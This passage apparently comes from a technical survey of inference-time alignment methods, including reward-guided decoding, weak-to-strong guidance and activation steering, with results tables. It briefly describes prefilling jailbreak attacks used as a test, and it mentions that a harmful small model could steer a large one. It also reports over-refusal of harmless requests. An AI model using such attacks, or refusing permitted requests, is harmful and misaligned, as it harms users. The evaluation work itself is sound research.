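Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the reward itself out of tokens. Their reward model has the form of a language model, and an answer's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens:

r(x,y) = log π_r(y₁|x) + log π_r(y₂|x, y₁) + …

They train it on ordinary preference pairs, so that the preferred answer gets the higher sum. The next-token probabilities are then proportional to

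p_base(z|s) · π_r(z|s)^(1/β)

Generating each token takes one pass through each model, however many candidate tokens there are. If the base model gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.4, the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and β = 1, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, which normalize to probabilities of 27% and 73%. The reward model can be much smaller than the model it steers, for example 7 billion parameters against 70 billion.

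Xu and colleagues proved that this form can represent any reward r, because log[exp(r) / sum of exp(r) over all answers] is a log-probability that differs from r only by a constant for each prompt. Decoding may still not reach π⋆, because the formula for π⋆ normalises once over complete answers, whereas GenARM normalises at every token, and the two generally give different results.

The form makes it easy to combine several goals. A developer can train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, multiply in both, and change their exponents for each user without retraining. *UniARM* (2026) works towards a single reward model that covers several goals. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a safety constraint, rather than a hand-picked weight, to balance reward against safety cost, and its combined score works with any of these decoders.

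Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) object in *LLMdoctor* that GenARM learns from one label per answer and has to spread it over all the tokens. It may give "and" or "the" a high reward to make the total fit the label, which dilutes the signal from the few tokens that matter. They also argue that a large model steered this way comes to imitate the small reward model, which limits the large model's quality.

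LLMdoctor gets its token rewards from the large model itself, using two prompts. One asks for helpful, accurate and polite answers, and the other for less helpful answers that leave out important information. For each token in a preference dataset, Shen and colleagues measure how much its log-probability differs between the prompts:

Δ = |log p(token | helpful prompt) − log p(token | unhelpful prompt)|

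The method divides Δ by its average over the answer, maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and sets small values to zero. The token's reward is this number if people preferred the answer and its negative if they rejected it. For example, a token with a probability of 0.30 under one prompt and 0.03 under the other has Δ = 2.3, and one with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48 has Δ = 0.04. If the average is 0.5, the first token gets a reward close to 1 or −1, and the second gets a reward close to 0.

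They then train a small "doctor" model on these rewards and use it to steer the large one. Training covers every stretch of every answer, and a 100-token answer contains 5,050 stretches. For each stretch, the doctor's probability of writing it has to match the change in a score based partly on the token rewards.

This deals with the filler words, but the sign of each reward still comes from the label on the whole answer. If a rejected answer contains a polite and correct sentence, that sentence's most distinctive tokens get negative rewards. The method also can't detect a quality that neither of the two prompts affects.

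### Steering only at uncertain positions

All these token-level methods steer at every position. Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), by Hu and colleagues, steers only where the base model is uncertain. They compared rules for choosing positions and found that this one works better than choosing by place in the answer.

SIA has a value model and a gate. Hu and colleagues trained the value models on about 117,000 existing answers, which an 8-billion-parameter reward model had scored. Training took a few hours on one GPU. They compared two training methods. The first, similar to that of Mudgal and colleagues, trains the value of every prefix to match the answer's final reward. The second requires only that the average of an answer's values match the reward.

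In theory, the first way is better because it leads to the true value if there are enough answers for each prefix, whereas the second allows a model to give 0 to every prefix except the last. But the dataset has few answers per prompt, so almost every prefix occurs only once. In practice, values trained in the first way were nearly constant after the first few tokens.

Hu and colleagues checked this by inserting the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into good answers. For Qwen3-1.7B on everyday conversations, the first kind of value model rated the phrase 1.3 standard deviations below the other tokens when it appeared in the middle of an answer, and the second kind rated it 4.8 below. At the very start, the first kind reacted more strongly. The second kind also detected subtler damage, such as a repeated sentence.

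They then steered every token with different sources of value. The table shows the rewards that a separate reward model assigned on 100 harmful requests (harmlessness) and 100 everyday instructions (helpfulness).

| Model and test | No steering | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Value model, every prefix matched | Value model, average matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
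| Qwen3-1.7B, helpfulness | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmlessness | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, helpfulness | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

On Qwen3-1.7B, ARGS raised the harmlessness reward from −6.47 to −3.51 but lowered the helpfulness reward from 1.81 to −9.57. Incoherent answers may explain both changes, because they are useless for harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Measuring only harmlessness would have made ARGS look like an improvement. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ARGS and Transfer Q*, which used reward models as small as the base models, while the value models learned from a larger reward model.

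The gate turns steering on when the entropy of the next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold. A threshold of about 1, the entropy of roughly 2.7 equally likely tokens, worked best for most models and tasks. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.67, so SIA would not steer. Entropy was higher on harmful requests, so the same threshold led to more steering on them. When steering is on, SIA reweights the ten most likely tokens by their values.

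On the full tests, steering only 20–80% of tokens was still better for nearly every model. Steering more brought no further gain and sometimes made the answers worse. A value model's errors do the most damage where the base model is confident. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01. If the value model overrates the wrong token by 5 points, which is not much on a scale like the one in the table, that token's weight is multiplied by 148 and the model picks it 60% of the time. Leaving confident positions unsteered avoids this and allows stronger steering elsewhere. When every token was steered, raising w clearly hurt the Qwen3 models on everyday instructions.

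Both reward models in these experiments come from the same family, so Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate answers to 100 prompts per test on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Model | Test | Base | Every token steered | SIA | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful requests | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Everyday instructions | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmful requests | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
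| Qwen3-4B | Everyday instructions | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful requests | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Everyday instructions | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

Most differences between steering every token and SIA are small enough to be chance, but they follow a pattern. Steering every token did slightly better on harmful requests for two of the three models, and worse on everyday instructions for all three. For Qwen3-4B, it did not change the quality of everyday answers, while SIA raised it by half a point. Steering every token therefore seems to harm mainly answer quality.

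### Why Qwen3 did better than Llama 3

With 20–40% of tokens steered, the Qwen3 base models matched or beat their instruct versions on most tests. The Llama 3 base models still trailed theirs on helpfulness and honesty. Hu and colleagues report that the Llama 3 base models caught up on safety, but GPT-4o's scores don't support this for Llama-3.2-3B, where the steered base model got 5.33 and the instruct version 9.04.

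Their explanation is that the Llama 3 base models write less fluently to begin with. In the Llama models' unsteered answers, 17–21% of three-word sequences were repeats, compared with 3–7% for Qwen3. The Llama models also copied more of the prompt and used numbered lists in at most 10% of answers, compared with 22–40% for Qwen3. When asked how to wrap a present neatly, Llama-3.2-3B compared the question to a calculus problem and then invented a conversation about it, while both Qwen3 models in the example gave numbered steps. SIA only chooses among the base model's ten most likely tokens, so it cannot help much if none of them leads to a good answer.

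Another of their examples suggests that the Qwen3 base models were already partly aligned before steering. When asked for help hacking into a company's database, the unsteered Qwen3-4B base model refused and introduced itself as "an AI language model programmed by OpenAI". It most likely learned this from chatbot answers in its pretraining data. SIA therefore probably added less alignment to these models than it appears to have, and a base model trained only on ordinary web text is likely to respond more as Llama 3 did.

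### Using the reward model's gradient

If good tokens are missing from the base model's top ten, a method has to find them elsewhere. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, look for them with the reward model's gradient, which estimates how much the score would change if a different token stood at a given position. One backward pass through the reward model gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary, however unlikely the language model finds it. Their method, GGRO, works like this:

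1. The model writes until the entropy of the next token exceeds a threshold.
2. The gradient picks the token that should raise the reward most, and the method inserts it.
3. The model continues from this token until the next uncertain position.
4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 a few times for the same segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

Lin and Zhang tested it on models that were already aligned. They combined harmful requests with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model has to continue. Models rarely refuse after such an opening, so this is a good test of whether a method can reach unlikely answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

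| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness (1–10) | MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 54.0% | 6.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 8.12 | 51.4% |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 4.4% | 8.41 | 50.3% |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 8.67 | 52.5% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 3.6% | 8.75 | 54.0% |

GGRO stopped more attacks than best-of-64, but it also refused more harmless requests, such as one for Minnie Mouse's home address. ARGS did no damage here, unlike on the Qwen3 base model. A strong reward model and an aligned starting model probably both helped.

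Lin and Zhang also show that GGRO's candidate segments get higher rewards than segments sampled from the model. This doesn't prove that the segments are better, since the reward model that scores them also supplies the gradient. A fairer test is to remove the gradient and sample segments instead, which raised the share of successful attacks from 26% to 38% but lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by only about one point. The gradient therefore helped most where the model would rarely have produced the right answer by itself.

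With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a weaker reward model, GGRO reduced the attack success rate only from 67.8% to 59.4%, about one percentage point better than CARDS. The gradient can suggest tokens that the language model would not usually produce, but the quality of the choice is limited by how accurately the reward model scores unfinished text.

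## Letting a small aligned model guide a large one

Aligning a small model takes far fewer resources than aligning a large one, and this step can often be skipped because someone has already released an aligned small model. However, a small model has less knowledge and is worse at reasoning. Several methods therefore combine the behaviour of a small aligned model with the knowledge of a large base model.

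To be worth running, the combination should outperform both the large base model and the small aligned model. Outperforming the base model is easy because base models answer badly. The small aligned model is the harder comparison, because anyone who can run the combination could run the small model alone with much less compute.

### Adding the small model's shift

One way to combine them is to measure how alignment changed a small model's next-token probabilities and apply the same change to a large base model. If s is the text so far and z a possible next token, then

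p(z|s) = p_large(z|s) · [p_small-aligned(z|s) / p_small-base(z|s)] / Z(s)

In log-probabilities, this adds the small model's shift, log p_small-aligned − log p_small-base, to the large model's score.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov et al., 2023) derives the formula from the solution to the RLHF objective. Any aligned model fits that solution exactly if we define the reward as β log(π_aligned/π_base), which is also the reward that DPO uses. The small pair therefore gives an estimate of the reward, and applying that estimate to a large base model approximates the large model's π⋆. The paper calls this emulated fine-tuning. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han et al., 2024) uses the same formula and calls it proxy tuning. Like GenARM, the method normalises at every token, so it only approximates π⋆ even with a perfect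 reward.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Suppose the next token can only be "Paris", which is correct, or "1955", the year he was born.

| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small aligned | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 · 0.90/0.40 = 0.675 | 85% |
| 1955 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 · 0.10/0.60 = 0.117 | 15% |

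Through alignment, the small model learned to answer the question asked, and its guidance makes the large model do the same. The small models' factual errors can also cancel out. If both small models give "London" twice the probability of "Paris", the ratio between their probabilities is the same for each city, so the large model's higher probability for "Paris" determines which city is favored.

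The method runs three models for every token, and all three must share a vocabulary. It also needs the large model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights.

### What the large model contributes

Liu and colleagues guided the base model Llama-2-70B with the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions.

| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B base | 70B base, proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
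| AlpacaFarm (everyday instructions), win rate | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| GSM8K | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| ToxiGen, toxic answers (lower is better) | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

They calculate that proxy tuning closes 88% of the gap between the base model and its chat version, averaged over the five tests. But by the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76%. On GSM8K, proxy tuning recovers only 9 of the 29 points that separate the small chat model from the large one.

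The result on open-ended TruthfulQA questions is more encouraging. The proxy-tuned model was truthful 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for the 70B chat model, and was nearly as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the weights unchanged may preserve knowledge that direct fine-tuning damages.

Code was the least successful case. Liu and colleagues used CodeLlama-7B-Python, a version of Llama-2-7B with further training on code, as the small tuned model. It solved 68.9% of HumanEval tasks within ten attempts. Adding the 70B base model raised this only to 70.7%, while a 70B model trained on code directly reached 89.2%. On a second set of programming problems, the combination did worse than the small model alone. Liu and colleagues argue that more general pretraining adds little once the small model has specialised.

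Mitchell and colleagues separated the effects of scale more carefully. They combined large base models with the shift of a small pair, and small base models with the shift of a large pair, in the Llama, Llama-2 and Falcon families. GPT-4 judged the answers to 512 questions. A large base model with a small pair's shift achieved nearly 70% of the factual improvement that comes from replacing the small aligned model with the large one. It improved helpfulness less, whereas a small base model with a large pair's shift mainly improved helpfulness.

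This supports half of the idea, since facts do seem to come from the large base model. But it also suggests that aligning a large model directly makes it helpful in ways that applying a small model's shift does not. The factual scores are rough, because GPT-4's labels matched those of human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error. The researchers judged GPT-4 correct in 77% of a sample of the disagreements.

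Unlike reweighting a base model's top ten tokens, the shift can promote very unlikely tokens. When Liu and colleagues trained the small model on GSM8K solutions, which put the final answer after four hash signs, more than 99.7% of the large model's answers did the same. The ability to promote unlikely tokens also makes the method vulnerable to noise. If the large base model gives a strange token a probability of one in 10,000 and the small base model gives it one in a million, the formula multiplies the small aligned model's probability by 100 before normalising. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring this factor for tokens to which the small aligned model gave a low probability. The number of factual errors per answer went from 0.300 to 0.289 with one cut-off and to 0.352 with a stricter one, so the change had no clear benefit.

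Multiplying the shift by a strength α gives some control over the result. On TruthfulQA, answers became more truthful as α rose from 0.2 to 2, but they were most informative at 0.4. Liu and colleagues suspect that a stronger shift makes the model decline to answer more often. Mitchell and colleagues instead mixed two shifts, one from a small model trained for helpfulness and one from a model trained for harmlessness. Changing the proportions moved the answers smoothly between the two goals without retraining. A 70B base model gave a better trade-off than a 7B one.

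### Ranking candidates by the shift

The change in log-probability from the small base model to the small aligned one can also be used to rank text that the large model has already written. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) samples several continuations from the large model, keeps those with the largest increase, and continues from them. Because the small models only score the text, the method works even if the large model has a different vocabulary or its probabilities are unavailable.

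Using Zephyr-7B-beta and its untuned version as guides raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Small models used in this test scored only about 10% on their own. A guide can therefore improve a stronger model, at least when that model has already had some alignment training.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, search more thoroughly:

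1. Choose a promising partial answer. Answers that the search has rarely visited get a bonus, which is larger where the large model is uncertain.
2. Let the large model extend it with several short chunks of text.
3. Score each extended answer by the small pair's shift, added up over its tokens.
4. Pass the best score back to the partial answers that led to it.
5. When the search budget runs out, return the complete answer that the small pair rates highest among the most promising ones.

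Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version guided models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows scores, with higher being better, from a separate reward model on instructions from the OpenAssistant dataset. Best-of-N also used the small pair's ranking.

| Large model | Unguided | Best-of-N | Weak-to-strong search | W2S-AlignTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B base | −9.15 | −10.40 | −9.53 | −7.56 |
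| Qwen2.5-7B base | −3.05 | −1.13 | −2.21 | −1.02 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | −3.45 | −2.19 | −1.44 | −1.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 1.01 |

The tree search did best on the two base models, and the older search did best on the two aligned ones. But even with guidance, the Llama-3-8B base model scored −7.56, which was worse than the −6.13 its one-billion-parameter guide, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, scored by itself. A better search does not help much where coverage is poor. Qwen2.5-7B started from a much higher score and ended well above its guide.

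### Using the shift of a single model

Alignment-aware decoding uses the same kind of shift without a second model size. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, take a model after DPO and the SFT version it started from. At each position, they keep the tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least 10% of its most likely token's, then choose the one that DPO raised most:

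highest log[π_DPO(z|s) / π_SFT(z|s)]

This is because even the ideal aligned model π⋆ keeps habits from the model it started from. In the moon-landing example with β = 1, the list of further prompts has the lowest reward but still has the highest probability of the three answers, 40.0%, because it started at 70%. Dividing each answer's final probability by its starting probability gives 0.6 for the list, 1.6 for the dull sentence and 4.2 for the clear explanation, which matches the order of their rewards. The 10% rule is necessary because the ratio is unreliable for rare tokens, and choosing tokens by the ratio alone usually produces garbled text.

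Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on OLMo-2 models. GPT-4-turbo preferred its answers to the DPO model's ordinary ones 71.5% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion. It preferred them to those from a version of emulated fine-tuning that used the same two models 58.1% and 55.8% of the time. People also preferred the method to ordinary decoding for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 58.7% of the time. The study collected 502 judgments across four comparisons, so that result is not far from what chance could produce. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on one of the datasets lost to ordinary decoding.

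The reference model has to match the aligned model. On one dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 19.27 with its own SFT version as the reference and 13.64 with ordinary decoding. Subtracting Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct instead lowered the score slightly, to 13.08. The method also needs two passes per token, and it gave mixed results for models trained with PPO. A team that has already trained a small model with DPO can use it to improve that model's output with fairly few resources, perhaps before using the model to guide a larger one.

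### Supplying a word where the large model is unsure

Nudging, the method of Fei and colleagues, follows from their finding that base and aligned models differ mostly where the base model is uncertain. It leaves the large model's probabilities alone and sometimes inserts a word:

1. The large base model writes until its most likely next token has a probability below a threshold, 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the other families.
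2. The small aligned model supplies the next word.
3. The base model continues from there.
4. The answer ends when the small model, at one of its turns, would end it within a few tokens.

Because the models exchange whole words, they do not need to share a vocabulary.

In one example, a girl eats one slice of an apple, her sister eats one more than she does, and her brother eats one more than the sister. Llama-2-70b adds 1 + 1 + 1 and answers 3. When Llama-2-7b-chat nudges it, the answer opens with a line about solving the problem step by step, works out one, two and three slices, and gives the correct total of 6.

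The table shows average accuracy over 11 tasks in maths, reasoning and general knowledge, with only an instruction before each question.

| Family (large, small) | Large base | Small aligned | Nudged | Large aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

Nudging did much better than either model alone in every model family, although the small model supplied only about 10% of the tokens. The most striking result was on a task that requires joining the last letters of several words. Gemma-2-27b got 6.7% right and the small Gemma model got 4.7%, but together they got 86.0%, more than the large aligned model's 82.0%. The large model evidently had the skill but needed prompting to work through the steps.

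Nudging's apparent lead over Llama-2-70b-chat depends on a single task, in which the model must track whether a coin is heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone. The large chat models tend to answer that the chance is 50%. Without this task, Nudging averages 57.9% and Llama-2-70b-chat averages 58.6%. Nudging also doesn't get the best performance from the base model. Gemma-2-27b scored 74.6% on GSM8K with Nudging, but about 82.6% with four solved examples in the prompt.

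On smaller samples of the same tasks, Nudging beat proxy tuning by 5 to 10 points in all three model families. Fei and colleagues suggest this is because exchanging tokens works better than adjusting probabilities. Another likely reason is that Nudging doesn't intervene where the large model is confident, so the small model has fewer chances to introduce errors. Nudging beat the URIAL prompt by 10 to 25 points on the 11 tasks but was about equal on open-ended instructions, where GPT-4o gave Llama-2-70b 4.24 out of 5 with Nudging and 4.39 with URIAL. A fixed prompt seems to be enough for the tone of a chat answer, while specialised tasks benefit from help when the large model is uncertain.

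A team can also keep using its old small model as the guide when a better base model comes out. Gemma-2-27b nudged by Llama-2-7b-chat got 65.3% on GSM8K, compared with 48.5% for Llama-2-70b-chat. The choice of guide still matters, since the same base model reached 43.3% with OLMo-7b-it and 74.6% with the small Gemma model. Using a larger Gemma model as the guide added little.

GPT-4o also rated the nudged models as much safer than the base models. But Fei and colleagues mainly tested whether models follow instructions and did not thoroughly examine bias or invented facts. They also warn that somebody could use a small model trained to be harmful to steer a large base model in the same way. Like the alignment method, this would not require training the large model.

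### Drafting the opening

Weak-to-Strong Decoding, which Song and colleagues published in 2025, uses the small model only at the start of an answer. It builds on their experiment showing that base models continue more easily after an aligned opening:

1. A small aligned model drafts the answer, up to 512 tokens by default.
2. The large base model reads the draft in one pass, which gives its probability for each token.
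3. At each position i, the method takes the geometric mean of the last six probabilities, (pᵢ₋₅ · … · pᵢ)^(1/6).
4. Where this mean first reaches 0.8, the method cuts off the draft, and the large model writes the rest.

Suppose the large model gives the first nine tokens of a draft these invented probabilities.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
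| Probability | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Mean of last six | | | | | | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

The large model takes over after the ninth token, once the 0.40 at position 3 has left the window. A rule based on single tokens would have switched after the second token, when the draft might be just "Here are".

The rule measures how predictable the draft is to the large model, not how good it is. A stock phrase or the next item in a repetitive list can be predictable without being good. In 100 answers by Llama-3-70B, Song and colleagues found that 57% of the switches to the large model came after the small model had begun a detailed answer, such as a structured list, and 33% came during an analysis of the question.

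They also trained a better small model, Pilot-3B. They collected 31,398 prompts, more than half of them from conversations shared online. The rest included requests from HH-RLHF and questions with false premises, but no maths or coding data. Three aligned models of 3, 27 and 70 billion parameters answered the prompts, and a reward model labelled the answers as preferred or rejected. They called the resulting dataset GenerAlign and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on its pairs with DPO to produce Pilot-3B.

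Training a 3-billion-parameter model is cheap, but this method depends on other developers' work. Pilot-3B started as an aligned model and learned from the answers of much larger aligned models. A team without access to those larger models would have to find its preference data elsewhere.

### How much is the small model's own writing?

Song and colleagues tested the small models alone and also tested Pilot-3B combined with three large base models. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled win rates, and the GSM8K prompts contained four solved examples.

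| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.95% | 79.45% | 54.27% |
| Pilot-3B | 43.79% | 77.26% | 49.39% |
| Llama-3-70B base | 2.45% | 82.18% | 54.27% |
| Llama-3-70B base with Pilot-3B | 20.13% | 82.18% | 56.10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B base | 2.48% | 82.34% | 51.83% |
| Llama-3.1-70B base with Pilot-3B | 23.65% | 82.49% | 53.05% |
| Gemma-2-27B base | 3.33% | 82.56% | 62.80% |
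| Gemma-2-27B base with Pilot-3B | 23.32% | 85.52% | 65.85% |

Training Pilot-3B lowered its scores by about two points on GSM8K and five on HumanEval, which is an alignment tax. The combinations showed no such loss compared with their base models. Their gains on HumanEval were only two to five tasks out of 164, so it is safer to conclude that the method did no harm than that it helped.

The AlpacaEval 2 scores are much less favourable to the method. All three combinations scored far higher than their base models, but Song and colleagues measured 43.79% for Pilot-3B alone, about twice the score of any combination. On this test, then, the large model made the answers worse when it took over from Pilot-3B. Song and colleagues report the 43.79% to show the effect of DPO on the small model and do not compare it with the combinations.

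Their other experiments fit this explanation. With Llama-3-70B, they varied the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8, the window from 1 to 12 tokens and the maximum draft from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Stricter settings delay the switch, so the small model writes more of the answer, and these settings raised the AlpacaEval 2 score. Longer drafts also helped, with diminishing returns. Replacing Pilot-3B with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct clearly lowered the score. Much of the preference gain therefore probably comes from the text Pilot-3B wrote. The large model also contributes something, since larger Gemma-2 models gained more from the same drafts than smaller ones.

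None of these changes had much effect on GSM8K, where the large model usually takes over early and writes most of the solution. This early handover also explains the lack of an alignment tax, but it lowers accuracy when the "large" model is the weaker one. Gemma-2-2B solves 33.59% of the problems alone and Pilot-3B solves 77.26%, but together they solve only 39.12%. The opening is predictable to Gemma-2-2B, so it takes over and makes its own mistakes. The switch rule doesn't take into account which model is better at the task.

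Song and colleagues argue against using the draft model for the whole answer because a small model cannot handle tasks as well as a large one. The combinations beat Pilot-3B by 5 to 8 points on GSM8K and 4 to 16 on HumanEval. But Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which anyone can download, comes close to the two 70B combinations on all three tests and beats one of them on HumanEval. A 70-billion-parameter base model probably stores many facts that these tests don't cover, but the figures don't show whether those facts are worth the cost of running it.

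Nudging had a clearer advantage over its small models, partly because Llama-2-7b-chat was much weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Llama-2-7b-chat got 25.5% on GSM8K, so a large model had more room to improve on it. As small aligned models improve, using them to guide large base models becomes less useful unless the base models improve as well.

Shen and colleagues object that a steered model comes to imitate its small guide, and this objection also applies to emulated fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues observed that the token probabilities in emulated fine-tuning were close to those of the small aligned model at most positions and very different at a few. In one answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, adding the large model changed a number and a few other words. Those few tokens can make an answer correct, so imitation is not necessarily a problem if the large model supplies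 the facts.

An aligned opening does not guarantee that the facts are right. In one test question, a swimmer asked for a workout of about 4,500 metres with a main set of fifteen 100-metre swims. Llama-3-70B with Pilot-3B produced a well-organised plan with a warm-up, a main set and a cool-down. However, it labelled the 1,500-metre main set as 3,000 metres, and gave the total as 4,500 metres when the distances add up to 4,100. The three rival methods that Song and colleagues show for this question also got the total wrong.

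## Editing activations and rewriting finished answers

A guide that picks or suggests tokens leaves the large model's own computation unchanged, and it usually cannot go back to fix an earlier mistake. Activation editing changes the numbers the model computes to produce its next token. Answer rewriting passes the model's finished answer to a second model for correction.

### Finding a direction and adding it

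A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token by an activation, a list of often several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as input. A trait such as toxicity often corresponds roughly to a direction in this space, so moving the activation that way strengthens the trait. The simplest way to find and use a direction has four steps:

1. Collect some answers that show the trait and others that do not.
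2. Run them all through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the averages: v = (average with the trait) − (average without it).
4. While the model writes, replace each activation h at that layer with h + αv.

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the trait. A developer can also remove the trait's component by replacing h with h − (h·v)v/(v·v). Both edits add almost no computation, but they need access to the model's internals, which restricts their use with closed models, as Pan and colleagues point out.

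The direction captures every consistent difference between the two sets of answers. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for caution and one for brevity. The cautious examples average (3, 2) and the careless ones (1, 1), where the second number differs because the cautious examples happened to be shorter. Then v = (2, 1), and adding it makes every answer more cautious and shorter. In a real model the numbers have no labels, so a developer may not notice the second effect until the answers get worse.

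### Directions from the model's own answers

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment, Simplified*, an earlier version of which had the title *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*, find directions without any human labels. Their method, AlignEZ, works like this:

1. For each question, the base model describes the traits of a helpful agent and of a harmful one.
2. It answers the question twice, once with each description in the prompt.
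3. The method discards pairs whose two answers have very similar activations.
4. At each layer, it subtracts the harmful answer's activation from the helpful one's. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the main directions along which these differences vary.
5. For a new question, it picks the five layers where the question's activation overlaps most with these directions, and edits the activations there.

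For each direction θ, the method uses one of two edits, depending on whether the task is to add helpful content or remove harmful content:

add: x ← x + tanh(x·θ) θ

remove: x ← x − max(0, x·θ) θ

The first edit moves the activation by at most one unit, and the second deletes its component along θ if that component is positive.

The self-made pairs are noisy. For two Llama models, a reward model scored the "helpful" answer higher in only 56–72% of pairs, depending on the task. SVD is robust to this noise because swapping the answers in a pair only flips the sign of their difference, which leaves the directions unchanged. For the same reason, SVD does not identify which end of a direction is the helpful one. The "add" edit pushes the activation further toward whichever end it is already on, so it seems to depend on the base model's activation already being on the helpful side.

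Adila and colleagues compared AlignEZ with two older steering methods that used human preference data from HH-RLHF. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds an average difference, as in the four steps above. Inference-time intervention (ITI) uses a direction from a classifier that separates the two kinds of answer. GPT-4 compared the edited answers with the base model's on maths and coding, commonsense reasoning, writing and harmful requests. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks.

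| Base model | ITI, human data | CAA, human data | AlignEZ, no human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.1 | −5.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.9 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.6 | 15.4 | 9.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 4.8 | 14.6 | 7.4 |

AlignEZ improved on the base model in 14 of 16 cases, and CAA in only 9. AlignEZ is more reliable, as Adila and colleagues conclude, but its average change over all 16 cases was 7.2 points, compared with 7.4 for CAA, whose results ranged from −11.6 to +44.2. The main benefit of AlignEZ is therefore that it needs no labels. Beating a base model is also a weak test, and some edits had almost no effect. On harmful requests, GPT-4 judged 93% of Mistral-Nemo's answers to be neither better nor worse than before.

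AlignEZ looks more useful when added to a small amount of training. Mistral-7B trained with DPO on 1% of a preference dataset, with AlignEZ added, matched the same model trained with DPO on 25%. Having the base model write more preference pairs is unlikely to help much, since their quality and variety both fell as it wrote more.

Adila and colleagues also tried to control two traits at once in Llama-3.2 3B. They could trade humour against helpfulness or harmlessness, but could barely separate helpfulness from harmlessness because the directions for those two traits were too similar. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, moving an activation one unit along the first also moves it 0.6 units along the second. A developer therefore can't use such a direction to make a model more helpful without also changing how cautious it is.

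### Following the gradient of a value function

A fixed direction takes no account of what the model has written so far. RE-Control, from Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, works out a new edit for every token:

1. A small network V learns from the model's own scored answers to predict the final reward from the activation s at each token.
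2. During generation, the edit u starts at zero, and the method repeats u ← u + η · ∇V(s + u), where η is the step size.
3. The method adds u to the activation, and the model picks its next token.

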